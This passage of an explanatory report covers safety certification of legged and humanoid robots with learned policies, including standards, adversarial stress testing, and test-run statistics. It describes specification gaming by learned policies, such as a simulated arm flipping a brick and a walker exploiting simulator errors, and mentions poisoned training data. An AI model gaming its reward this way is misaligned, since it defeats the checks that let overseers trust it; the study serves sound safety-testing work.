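Balance control therefore becomes part of the safety system. A speed monitor normally protects people by stopping the robot, but this works only if the robot stays upright. To keep its balance, the robot may have to take an extra step or swing its arms, possibly towards the person. Under most safety standards, a stop must not introduce new hazards, and a recovery step can break that rule while preventing a worse accident. Prather and Keller want application-specific standards to define the right behaviour. They also conclude that engineers cannot eliminate the hazard of instability in such robots and can only reduce it and judge whether the remaining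 risk is acceptable.

A second difficulty is that a robot can fall with every part in working order. Prather and Keller argue that a rate of failures per hour describes this hazard badly, because a fall depends on what the robot is doing and on its surroundings. A made-up example shows how much the surroundings matter:

$$\text{falls per hour} = \text{shoves per hour} \times \text{probability of a fall per shove}$$

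Suppose a robot recovers from 999 out of 1,000 shoves of a certain strength. In a quiet plant room, where it is shoved that hard once a month, it falls about once in 83 years of continuous work. In a crowded loading bay with ten such shoves an hour, it falls about every 100 hours. If a certifier treated balance as a safety function and required PL d, the robot would have to fall less than once in a million hours, which in the loading bay means less than once in ten million shoves. Even the plant-room rate, about 1.4 falls in a million hours, is too high.

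The sum also treats the probability of a fall as a fixed property of the robot, like the failure rate of a relay. The experiment by Shi and colleagues showed that this probability depends on who chooses the pushes, so a certifier who reports a single figure has to state who chose them.

Prather and Keller also found no standard way to validate balance as a safety function. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, including control methods that cope with hardware faults and falls, while far fewer address standards.

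### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have met the same difficulty. A driver-assistance camera can have no fault and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, does not cover this failure because it deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from gaps in the specification or limits of the technology.

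Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that turn a limitation into a hazard. They sort scenarios by whether each is known and whether it is hazardous. For a known hazardous scenario, they can improve the function or restrict its use, then test the result. They also have to look for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They continue this work after release, as road use reveals new cases.

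For the four-legged inspection robot, a triggering condition might be a wet ramp combined with a sharp turn and a knock from a passing trolley. The robot might cope with any two of these but not all three. A fault analysis would miss the problem because the motors, sensors and computer all work as specified.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so a certifier cannot certify a robot to it. Prather and Keller recommend a comparable approach for humanoids and note that such analysis is uncommon in robotics. This would be a clear improvement because it would give certifiers a reason to demand a search for unknown failures as well as results under known conditions. But engineers usually begin such an analysis by comparing what a function should do with what it can do, and both are hard to write down for a learned policy.

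### What reinforcement learning adds

A hand-written balance controller would share every problem described so far, but learning adds others, starting with the specification. In conventional development, engineers write down what the system must do, divide that into smaller requirements and trace each one to the code that fulfils it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft aviation standard for machine learning from SAE International and EUROCAE, describes how this process breaks down because people cannot directly understand a learned model's design, and its low-level details do not trace back to functional needs.

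The reward is the nearest thing to a specification in reinforcement learning, and a policy can earn it in ways nobody wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and was rewarded according to the height of the red brick's underside. The policy turned the red brick upside down, which raised the underside without any stacking. Anyone watching would have noticed this, but a walking policy that scores well by leaving itself little margin on one side would be much harder to spot, and the problem would not show in its reward.

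Measuring code coverage does not help much with learned controllers. For critical software, engineers check that their tests exercise every statement and branch, since an untested branch may hide a mistake. A neural network, however, consists largely of multiplications and additions that all run for every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about the policy's behaviour.

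The policy also influences which situations it will face. Testers can run every version of a network that recognises people on the same photographs, because its answers do not affect which photographs it receives. A walking policy, however, changes its next input each time it moves a leg, so sensor recordings from an old policy stop matching as soon as a new one chooses a different movement. For example, a new policy with a longer stride will meet slopes and kerbs in postures that the old one never took.

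Assurance methods that start from data are hard to apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, suggests that authorities ask how the developer selected and labelled its datasets and whether they are representative. These questions suit a collection of photographs, but a walking policy's data come from the simulator and the policy itself, so the certifier would have to ask about the simulator, the randomised ranges and the reward instead. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, because the original is suited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and does not carry over directly. The adapted method is iterative and is demonstrated on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding.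 Such a vehicle can stop without falling over, so the example does not address the harder problem of balance.

Training depends on random starting weights, actions and simulated conditions, all generated from a number called the *seed*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms. Because policies trained the same way can differ in quality, a certifier has to assess the policy that will ship and cannot rely instead on an audit of the training procedure or a good result from another policy it produced.

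A controller can also learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. That trick would fail at once on a real floor. But a controller that relies on a smaller error, such as a simulated motor that responds a few milliseconds faster than the real one, could pass every simulated test if the tests use the same simulator. Passing is then poor evidence of how the robot will behave outside the simulator, so the tester needs a second simulator or, better, trials on the real robot.

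The last complication is that robots can change after release. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) contrasts traditional robots, whose behaviour is programmed, with systems that learn through continuous interaction and adapt in real time. The paper treats this adaptivity as a source of new safety problems. A policy with fixed weights can adapt its steps to a slippery floor, and tests can in principle cover that. But if the weights themselves change during use, the robot gradually becomes different from the one that was tested.

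Under the rule for *offline* learning in aviation described by EUROCAE (2021), a system does not learn in operation. It may collect data, but developers retrain the model in a separate environment and release the result as a new version. A walking robot could follow the same rule. A certificate could then refer to a specific version of the policy, but someone would have to decide which tests to repeat for each new version.

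### How the safety documents respond

The main functional-safety document on AI is a technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used as a tool to design safety functions. The second arrangement, which keeps the safety function separate from the AI, is what already makes a robot arm with a learned policy manageable. But the report gives guidance rather than binding requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out, so a certifier cannot fail a product against it.

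Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will contain requirements, guidance and examples in three separate parts. Part 1 is meant for use with the existing functional-safety standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it as a project in May 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. The published scopes cover AI technology in general and do not single out reinforcement learning. How useful the specification is for a balancing robot will depend largely on whether the examples include a machine that has no safe state without its controller.

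Aviation authorities have long experience in approving safety-critical software, but they have not yet accepted reinforcement learning. The first issue of the standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe) covers only supervised learning completed before the system enters service. It also goes no higher than assurance level C, which excludes the functions whose failure would have the most serious consequences. A second issue is to add other techniques, including reinforcement learning.

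SAE International and EUROCAE say they kept the standard's scope narrow to limit risk from novelty. Their stated reasons concern learning in service and how a model is built into a larger system, and none is specific to reinforcement learning. A walking policy that stops learning before delivery would satisfy the ban on learning in service but still fall outside the standard. One plausible explanation is that the committee controls supervised learning through the training data and would need new objectives for rewards and simulators to cover reinforcement learning.

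This will probably take a while. The committee had received about 1,800 comments in its first American ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. By October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed 31 December 2026 as the target for ED-324 and 30 June 2027 as the deadline for a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard.

EASA has moved a little further. In November 2025, it proposed general AI specifications that cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, EASA also opened comments on a new draft of its concept paper, which does address reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). The draft is technical guidance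 that may feed into later rules, so a robotics committee could borrow ideas from it but would have no adopted aviation requirement to cite.

### Keeping the policy out of the safety function

These problems can be avoided if the policy has no safety function. The policy handles walking and carrying, while a conventional safety function protects people, as TR 5469 allows. This works well for any robot that is safe once it stops, including a wheeled robot on a broad base. For a balancing robot, it works only if people stay safe whatever the policy does.

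Keeping people away is the surest way to arrange that. A fence works, and so does a scanner at the edge of a large enough area. Suppose the scanner cuts the power 0.2 seconds after somebody walks in, and a stationary humanoid 163 cm tall then takes 1.1 seconds to fall. At 1.6 m/s, a usual design figure for walking speed, the person covers about 2.1 m in those 1.3 seconds. Adding the robot's height gives a minimum distance of about 3.7 m, and more if the robot was moving. There is often that much room around a factory workstation, but not in an ordinary corridor.

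The engineer could also make the fall itself harmless. A light, low robot with a soft shell might fall without causing harm, so cutting its power would lead to a safe state. Current humanoids are far from this. Of the more than 160 models in the data Prather and Keller used, all except those from the companies 1X and Clone have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

Because it has four legs, the inspection robot can also stand with locked joints if its feet are on the ground and its centre of mass lies above the area between them. At a trot it often has only two feet down, so it must place the others before it locks. If the policy places them, the policy is part of the safety function again. A separate stopping controller could place them instead, but the maker would have to show that this controller can take over from any posture the policy might reach. The maker would therefore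 need a runtime safeguard that must also keep the robot balanced.

The maker could instead restrict the robot to a slow crawl near people, with three feet always on the ground and the centre of mass above the triangle they form. The robot could then lock its joints at almost any moment. A conventional monitor would check the speed and the foot contacts, and intervene if the policy broke the rule.

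Once the robot stands locked, its resistance to a push follows from geometry. A steady horizontal push at the height of the centre of mass tips a rigid body when it exceeds

$$F = \frac{m\,g\,b}{h}$$

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, b the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge over which the body tips, and h the height of the centre of mass. With b at 15 cm and h at 40 cm, the 50 kg inspection robot withstands about 184 newtons, roughly the weight of 19 kg. A 66 kg humanoid with b at 10 cm and h at 90 cm tips at about 72 newtons, which a person could easily exert by stumbling against it. The inspection robot's maker can therefore keep the policy out of the safety function in a corridor if it accepts a slow robot, while the maker of a walking humanoid will usually have to produce evidence about the policy itself.

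## How does adversarial testing find failures that routine tests miss?

Routine push tests give the maker of a walking robot little of the evidence it needs, because testers choose the pushes before they know anything about the robot's weak points. In *adversarial testing*, testers first set *disturbance limits*, which are the largest and fastest-changing pushes, sensor errors and commands that the test may apply. An *adversary*, usually an algorithm but sometimes a person, then searches within those limits for conditions that make the robot fail.

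### What the adversary has to find

The adversary has to choose a whole sequence of disturbances, one for each time step. Written as a formula, the task is to

$$\text{find } \delta_0, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \ \text{ such that } \ s_t \in E \ \text{ for some } t \le T,$$

$$\text{with } \ |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ |\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}| \le \rho.$$

Here δ_t is the disturbance at time step t, s_t is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and T is the length of the test. E is the set of states that count as failure. A disturbance can be no larger than ε and can change by no more than ρ from one step to the next. If the adversary can use several disturbances at once, such as a force and a sensor error, each has its own ε and ρ.

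The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on what counts as a failure and how strong the attacks can be. Shi and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, counted a fall or a collision of the robot's body as a failure. Under that definition, a robot that staggers half a metre sideways into a person's path passes. They used experience with robots in the field to limit the attacks, since knocking over a 50 kg robot with a force of 10,000 newtons is uninformative.

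Random sampling is poorly suited to this problem. A policy that makes fifty decisions a second makes 100 in a two-second test. If the adversary could only push left or right at each step, it would still have about 10³⁰ sequences to choose from. Many of them might topple the robot, but a random sequence seldom will, because its pushes largely cancel out. A force of 100 newtons held for one second would change the speed of a free 50 kg mass by 2 m/s. If the tester instead picks a random direction fifty times a second, the typical net change is only about 0.28 m/s.

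A steady push does not cancel itself out, but a competent policy can lean into it. The dangerous sequences of pushes depend on what the robot is doing. For example, a push may come as the robot's weight shifts onto one leg, then reverse direction as the robot steps to recover.

Testers can do better than choosing cases at random, even without training a model. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes one such method, *adaptive random testing*. It assumes that failing cases lie close together, so after a series of passes the tester picks the next case far from those already tried.

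Another option is *differential evolution*, which keeps a population of candidate disturbances, mixes them, and retains the more damaging ones. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) used it in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* to look for motor errors that would disrupt a simulated four-legged robot. They made each of the robot's eight joints stronger or weaker by a fixed percentage. Given the same computing time, differential evolution found more damaging errors than random search did, and it concentrated them on the leg the robot relied on most. Errors of up to 30% significantly reduced the robot's reward.

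On a simulated humanoid with seventeen joints, differential evolution did no better than random search, and neither found an effective attack. Otomo and colleagues conclude that the humanoid is robust and suggest that it learned how not to fall by falling often in training. That may be right, but a search too weak to find effective attacks would have produced the same result.

### Training the adversary

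A search over eight fixed numbers is fairly small, but a sequence of pushes on two axes over 100 steps takes 200 numbers, and the best push at each step depends on how the robot responded to the last one. Shi and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train the adversary itself, a second neural network that receives the robot's observations and outputs the next disturbance. The walking policy stays fixed while the adversary trains against it in simulation. The method doesn't require knowledge of how the policy was trained.

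Its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert\theta_i\rVert_\infty .$$

The first term subtracts a point for every time step in which the robot has not failed, so the adversary gets the most reward by causing a failure quickly. At first, this term alone would give the adversary little to learn from, because all its early attempts would receive equally low rewards. The auxiliary reward r^aux therefore gives it some reward when the robot tilts, its body rocks, or a motor exceeds its torque limit.

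The last term makes the attack smoother. An adversary trained without it tends to flip between the largest pushes in opposite directions, which a real floor or sensor rarely does. θ_i stands for the weights in layer i of the adversary's network. The product of the layers' norms (a measure of how large their weights are) limits how sharply the output can change when the input changes a little. A larger λ gives a smoother attack. Training can still sacrifice smoothness for a more successful attack, so testers need the hard limit ρ to rule out abrupt changes.

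It would be simpler to give the adversary the negative of the robot's own reward, which is the conventional choice. Shi and colleagues tried this and several other variants:

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations until it settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward, as above | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the robot's reward | 320 | No |
| Without the cost for each step the robot survives | 280 | No |
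| Without the credit for tilting and rocking | 650 | Yes |
| Without the credit for excess torque | 720 | Yes |

The negated reward fails as an objective for the adversary because of how engineers reward walking. In their set-up, a fallen robot receives no reward, while one that walks badly receives penalties for missing its target speed and straining its motors. If a robot loses one point for each step of bad walking, staying up for 500 steps gives it a total of −500, while falling immediately gives it 0. An adversary that minimizes the total will therefore keep the robot standing.

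An adversarial test that minimises the robot's own reward can cause falls if falling loses the robot enough reward. Otomo and colleagues made their robot fall this way. Its reward included one point for every time step, so it lost points by falling early. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses the negated reward, on a simulated ANYmal that earns points for forward speed, and a fall should lose that robot a lot of reward too. A test that relies on the robot's own reward could therefore be severe for one robot and nearly harmless for another. Rewarding the adversary for the failure itself avoids this problem.

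### Routine pushes, volunteers and a learned adversary

Shi and colleagues first targeted the simple walking controller that survived the routine pushes but fell every time to learned ones. They limited all pushes to 100 newtons on each axis and allowed the adversary to push forwards, backwards and to only one side.

The adversary could change the direction of its push fifty times a second, whereas none of the routine tests did so more than once every two seconds. Some of its advantage must have come from this speed, which a better random test could match. But speed does not explain all of it. The team trained another policy under random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. That policy withstood larger forces than one without that training, but a learned adversary still made it fall.

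A human tester can also respond to what the robot is doing, so the team invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller. They used joysticks to push the simulated robot with up to 100 newtons and to alter its sideways and turning commands. After learning the controls, each volunteer had five minutes, and only three made the robot fall. For a fair comparison, the team trained an adversary that could not see the robot's joints and could change its output only five times a second.

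| Attacker | Average time until the fall | Average roll rate in the fall |
|---|---|---|
| First successful volunteer | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Second | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Third | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

Five minutes is very short compared with the adversary's training, and an experienced test engineer with a week might do much better. Still, the trial casts doubt on the common practice of pushing a robot around, fixing what goes wrong and stopping when it no longer fails. Developers often test this way, but most of these volunteers would have stopped without finding anything.

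The falls the adversary caused were also more violent. This matters to anyone standing nearby, because a robot rolling at 5 radians per second makes a quarter turn in about 0.3 seconds.

Learned attacks work on conventional controllers too. In simulation, Shi and colleagues used them to topple a Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, running a *model predictive controller*, which uses a physical model to plan movements several steps ahead. A standards committee could therefore write the same test for learned and programmed controllers, without having to classify each robot.

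### The controller from the DARPA challenge

The second target was much tougher and had rarely failed in the field. Miki and colleagues had trained it for caves and snowy mountains, and team CERBERUS used it in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

Shi and colleagues gave the adversary three kinds of disturbance:

- **Commands:** changes of up to 0.5 m/s in the walking command and 0.5 rad/s in the turning command.
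- **Sensing:** errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own orientation.
- **Forces:** up to 15 newtons on the feet, about the weight of 1.5 kg, to imitate stumbling and slipping.

The adversary could change each disturbance by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so a disturbance took at least 0.2 seconds to rise from zero to its limit. The adversary toppled the robot when it combined any two or all three kinds of disturbance, but not when it used only one. A robot could therefore pass separate tests for pushes, sensor errors and commands, yet fall when two of them coincide.

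The team then tested the attack on a real ANYmal on flat ground. They left out the forces, which they could not reproduce accurately outside simulation, and disturbed only the commands and the orientation estimate. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and on hardware. They stopped a hardware run before the robot hit the ground to avoid damage. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2°, the robot stayed upright in both settings.

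The agreement between simulation and hardware is probably the most valuable result in the study. An adversarial search needs a huge number of falls, which is practical only in simulation, and a weakness found there was also present in the physical robot. The 2° result is weaker evidence because the team scaled down an attack learned for 3°. An adversary trained for 2° might have found a different sequence that worked.

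### Retraining the robot, then attacking again

To fix the weaknesses they had found, Shi and colleagues continued training the DARPA controller, replacing random disturbances with the learned adversary in 5% of cases. They kept the share low because constant attacks can make a policy overcautious. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained controller. None succeeded in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5° and, on the real robot, further disturbances from an operator. The retrained robot also kept its footing on a wet whiteboard, where the old version soon lost its balance. It followed commands about as accurately as before, with the average error changing by less than 0.01 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

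For a certifier, the failed re-attack is weaker evidence than the first success, because a successful attack proves that a dangerous sequence exists, while a failed one shows only that this search did not find one. Each run of the method tends to find only one way to make the robot fall, and the team acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. When the team changed the weights in the adversary's reward, the adversary instead made the robot strike its own leg or overload a knee motor.

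Retraining a robot to resist one attack can leave it vulnerable to another. The team retrained the simple controller after the one-sided attack, then trained a second adversary that could push from either side. This adversary made the robot fall, mostly by pushing from the side the first adversary could not use. If testing had stopped after the first repair, the robot would have resisted the known attack but still fallen to similar pushes from the other side.

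Game-playing systems have a longer record of attacks and repairs. Gleave and colleagues (2020) popularised the term *adversarial policy* for an opponent trained against one fixed player. In their simulated contests between humanoids, such opponents often won with movements that looked aimless. The best-known later target is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beat KataGo even when it searched up to ten million positions before each move. The attack leads KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. One member of the research team, a strong Go player, learned to win this way without a computer's help.

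KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports attacks on the retrained networks by new adversaries, one of which beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games. It exploited a different weakness from the first, getting KataGo to give away two stones again and again. The 91% applies to a fairly short search of 512 positions per move, and the attack worked less well when KataGo searched longer.

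Weaknesses in a walking robot's policy may be easier to fix than those in a Go program, because limits on disturbances give the robot's adversary far less freedom than a Go player has, and physics smooths out many small errors. But after the developers of the Go program KataGo had retrained it for a year against the attack they knew about, a new adversary still found another. An evaluation should therefore use an adversary trained against the final version of the policy, since the robot is most likely to survive the attack its maker used for retraining.

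### Searching for the most likely failure

The ETH Zurich method looks for any failure within the limits and treats all permitted sequences alike. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable failure instead. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. In the form given by *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the problem is

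$$\text{maximise } \ P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } \ s_t \in E,$$

where a_t is what the environment does at step t, such as a gust or a pedestrian's movement, and P is the probability of the whole sequence. The solver, often a reinforcement-learning algorithm, treats the simulator as a closed box. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator only has to report how likely each environment action was and whether a failure has occurred. A sequence that ends without a failure incurs a penalty, and testers can make the penalty smaller for a near miss.

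Adaptive stress testing could suit a walking robot, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a disturbance varies independently from step to step along a bell curve, and that the robot can be toppled either by a single disturbance five standard deviations from the average or by three disturbances of two standard deviations each, in the right order. The second sequence is about 665 times as likely (e raised to the power 6.5), but a list of extreme conditions would contain only the first. Adaptive stress testing would rank the second sequence higher, and a maker should also fix that failure first.

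The method needs a probability for every disturbance, which is hard to supply for a new robot. It requires knowing how often floors are wet, how hard people bump into the machine and how sensor errors persist from one moment to the next. If those figures are guesses, the ranking of failures is also a guess. Setting limits on disturbances also takes judgement, but much less.

The search can go wrong in two ways. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a solver rewarded for likely events may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. They addressed this with an exploration method from video-game research. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the solver tends to return the same kind of failure repeatedly, often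 one that no driver could have avoided. They found a wider range of useful failures by building knowledge about driving into the search. A robotics test would need a similar rule to discount failures the policy could not have avoided, such as a fall when the floor is pulled away.

Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for conditions in which one system fails and another does not. This could be very useful when the maker of a certified robot updates its policy, because testers could search directly for disturbances that the old version survived and the new one does not.

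### Humanoids and manipulation since 2025

Researchers have since applied the ETH Zurich approach to humanoids and made the attacks more selective. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, attacked policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation. Their adversary can disturb the robot's sensor readings, motor commands and joint torques, but it is penalized for each time step in which it does so, so it learns to attack selectively. The adversary did not disturb the robot on flat ground, but made it fall with a few brief disturbances as the robot prepared to climb stairs. The timing of the attacks can show developers which moments in a movement are fragile.

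The team trained policies in three ways and tested each under random disturbances and under the learned adversary, with the same limits for both:

| Training of the policy | Success under random disturbances | Success under the learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Without disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| With random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| With the learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A buyer who saw only the random test would think the second and third policies were nearly equal. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the four routine push tests because the random and adversarial disturbances had the same limits. The 95.7% figure deserves some caution because the paper does not describe training a new adversary against the finished policy.

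Zhang and colleagues tested the policies on a real G1 on difficult ground, without attacks, 20 times on each terrain. The policy trained with random disturbances succeeded 9 times on the stairs and 11 times on the slopes, while the one trained against the adversary succeeded 17 and 18 times. This supports the idea that a simulated adversary finds weaknesses that matter on real ground, though it does not show that the same attack sequences occur there.

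*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that control robots handling objects. The models had learned from demonstrations, and they succeeded in 96% to 98% of attempts on ten standard tasks with bowls and plates. The team then varied the scene through 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the lamp, and some colours. To find varied failures, their search groups scenes by the model's internal response to the first view and looks for a difficult scene in each group.

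Random sampling did well here, finding hundreds of scenes in which a model sometimes failed. It found fewer for the stronger models, and the scenes resembled one another. The contrast with walking makes sense because a badly placed camera disturbs the robot from start to finish, so the search doesn't have to time the disturbance. For a robot arm, a certifier might reasonably begin with random scenes and save the more demanding search for policies that pass them.

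The strongest of the three models succeeded in 98.4% of attempts on the standard scenes and 38% on the scenes that the new search had collected. The 38% doesn't measure how often the model would fail in a kitchen, because the team had selected those scenes because the model failed in some of them. Estimating a failure rate from a search takes extra steps. After training on its own successes in difficult scenes, the model reached 82% on the collected scenes and lost about three percentage points on the standard tasks.

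Zhao and colleagues also discarded any scene in which all four attempts failed, because they needed successful attempts to train on. A safety test should keep those scenes, after someone has checked that the task was possible.

Other work varies the objects or the robot's own errors. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that slight changes to an object's shape cause severe failures in grasping and insertion that standard evaluations miss. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) simulates execution errors in robot arms and helps the model compensate, but warns that its higher success rates do not guarantee safety. For industrial use, *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates simulated trials near the boundary between success and failure, then fits a risk model that a maker can use to set operating limits.

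Safeguards need adversarial testing, just as policies do. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) searches for conditions in which a humanoid's *safety filter*, which corrects unsafe commands from the main controller, is less effective. A maker that relies on such a filter to justify a weak policy would have to show that the filter also works under adversarial testing.

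### Could these failures happen in ordinary use?

A learned adversary times its disturbances to the robot's state so that they do the most harm, whereas wet floors and noisy sensors are not timed to make the robot fail. Adversarial testing may therefore find sequences that never occur in practice, in which case a maker could spend months fixing a problem that doesn't matter.

The size of the disturbances, at least, is realistic. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements while it walked indoors on flat ground. The error peaked at almost 3°, the limit they had given the adversary. They add that such errors grow on uneven or slippery ground. *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (2026) reports similar errors for another four-legged robot, the Vision 60, with several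 estimation methods giving rotation errors of about 0.9° to 2.0° on walks of around 50 metres. These figures cover whole walks, so momentary peaks may well have been higher.

Combined disturbances are also plausible, because one event can cause several. When a foot slips, the robot receives an unexpected force, and its estimator, which partly relies on the feet staying put, becomes less accurate. *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the amount of slip and estimation error. Slip accounts for a little under half of the variation in the error, so testing slip and estimation error separately is hard to defend. Awkward commands could easily arrive at the same moment if a person or a larger model is steering the robot away from an obstacle.

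Estimation errors have also made a robot fall without any adversary. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a commercial humanoid trained to dance. Its training included sensor noise that averaged out to zero, but on the real robot the position estimate drifted and stayed wrong. The robot adjusted its movements to the false position and fell in passages where it stood on one leg. It completed the routine only on a foam mat with somebody steadying it. After the developers trained it with persistent errors, it danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a safety rope. This better policy earned a lower reward in simulation than the one that fell (35.4 against 40.3), so choosing between them by reward would have selected the worse policy.

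The measurements show that errors of nearly 3° happen and can coincide with slips, but not how often their timing follows the particular pattern that makes the robot fall. Shi and colleagues call the risk non-negligible but don't estimate it. Even a rare pattern could occur repeatedly in a large fleet. If 100 robots each walk for 4,000 hours a year at two steps a second, they take about 2.9 billion steps, so a coincidence that occurs once in a billion steps would happen about three times a year.

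The objection is a good reason not to treat a successful attack as a prediction of accidents, but it doesn't justify ignoring an attack whose disturbances are all within measured ranges. A maker can still rebut a particular attack with field data, for example by showing that the robot's estimator never drifts in the way the attack requires.

### Adverse conditions and attackers

The adversary in a safety test usually represents bad luck, although the vocabulary of this research, which comes partly from computer security, includes words such as "attack" and "adversary" that suggest a person who wants to do harm. Otomo and colleagues say explicitly that their motor errors represent modelling errors, noise or physical faults rather than malice.

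Security researchers interpret the ETH Zurich study differently. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites it as evidence that an attacker could exploit vulnerable phases of a robot's stride. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers, many on deliberate attacks such as false sensor signals, poisoned training data and instructions that bypass safety rules.

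Tests for adverse conditions and tests for attacks can use the same search algorithm, but they need different limits. The limits for adverse conditions come from measuring how slippery the floors get in the operating domain, how far the estimator drifts, and how hard people bump into the robot. The limits for an attack depend on what the attacker can reach and alter, and a false sensor signal may be far larger than any natural error. The remedies also differ. Encrypting the command link may keep an intruder from steering the inspection robot, but it doesn't help a robot that slips on a wet ramp while its tilt estimate is off by 3°.

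## What can a given number of test runs prove?

The inspection robot's maker cannot test every push on every floor, so its safety claims rest on a limited number of runs. Statistics gives exact answers in the simplest case, where each run either succeeds or fails, testers draw each run's conditions independently from the same range, and the policy does not change between runs.

### Success rates

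If a robot's true success rate is p, the probability that it succeeds in at least k of n runs is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The tester knows the number of successes k and the number of runs n, but not the true success rate p. The lower *exact binomial bound* is the value of p below which a result this good would be implausible. For a 95% interval, statisticians usually allow 2.5% at each end. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the lower end is about 68%, because a robot with that true rate would score 18 or more only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 99%, the rate at which a robot would score 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

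China's new humanoid standards set a minimum success rate of 90% for grasping rigid objects. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts appears to meet this exactly, but its long-run failure rate could plausibly be nearly one in three.

To show that the true rate is at least 90%, only the lower end matters, so the whole 5% can go there. If every run succeeds, the sum shrinks to a single term, and the bound is

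$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 28 successes in a row, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the robot's success rate is 89.9%, and after 29 it is 90.2%. The robot therefore needs 29 straight successes to show a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2%, using a two-sided interval with 2.5% at each end, while the one-sided bound is 86.1%. A standard has to specify which bound it means.

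The next table compares how often robots of different quality would pass two possible rules.

| True success rate | Passes "at least 18 of 20" | Passes "29 of 29" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | Almost never |
| 80% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 68% | 5% |
| 95% | 92% | 23% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 75% |

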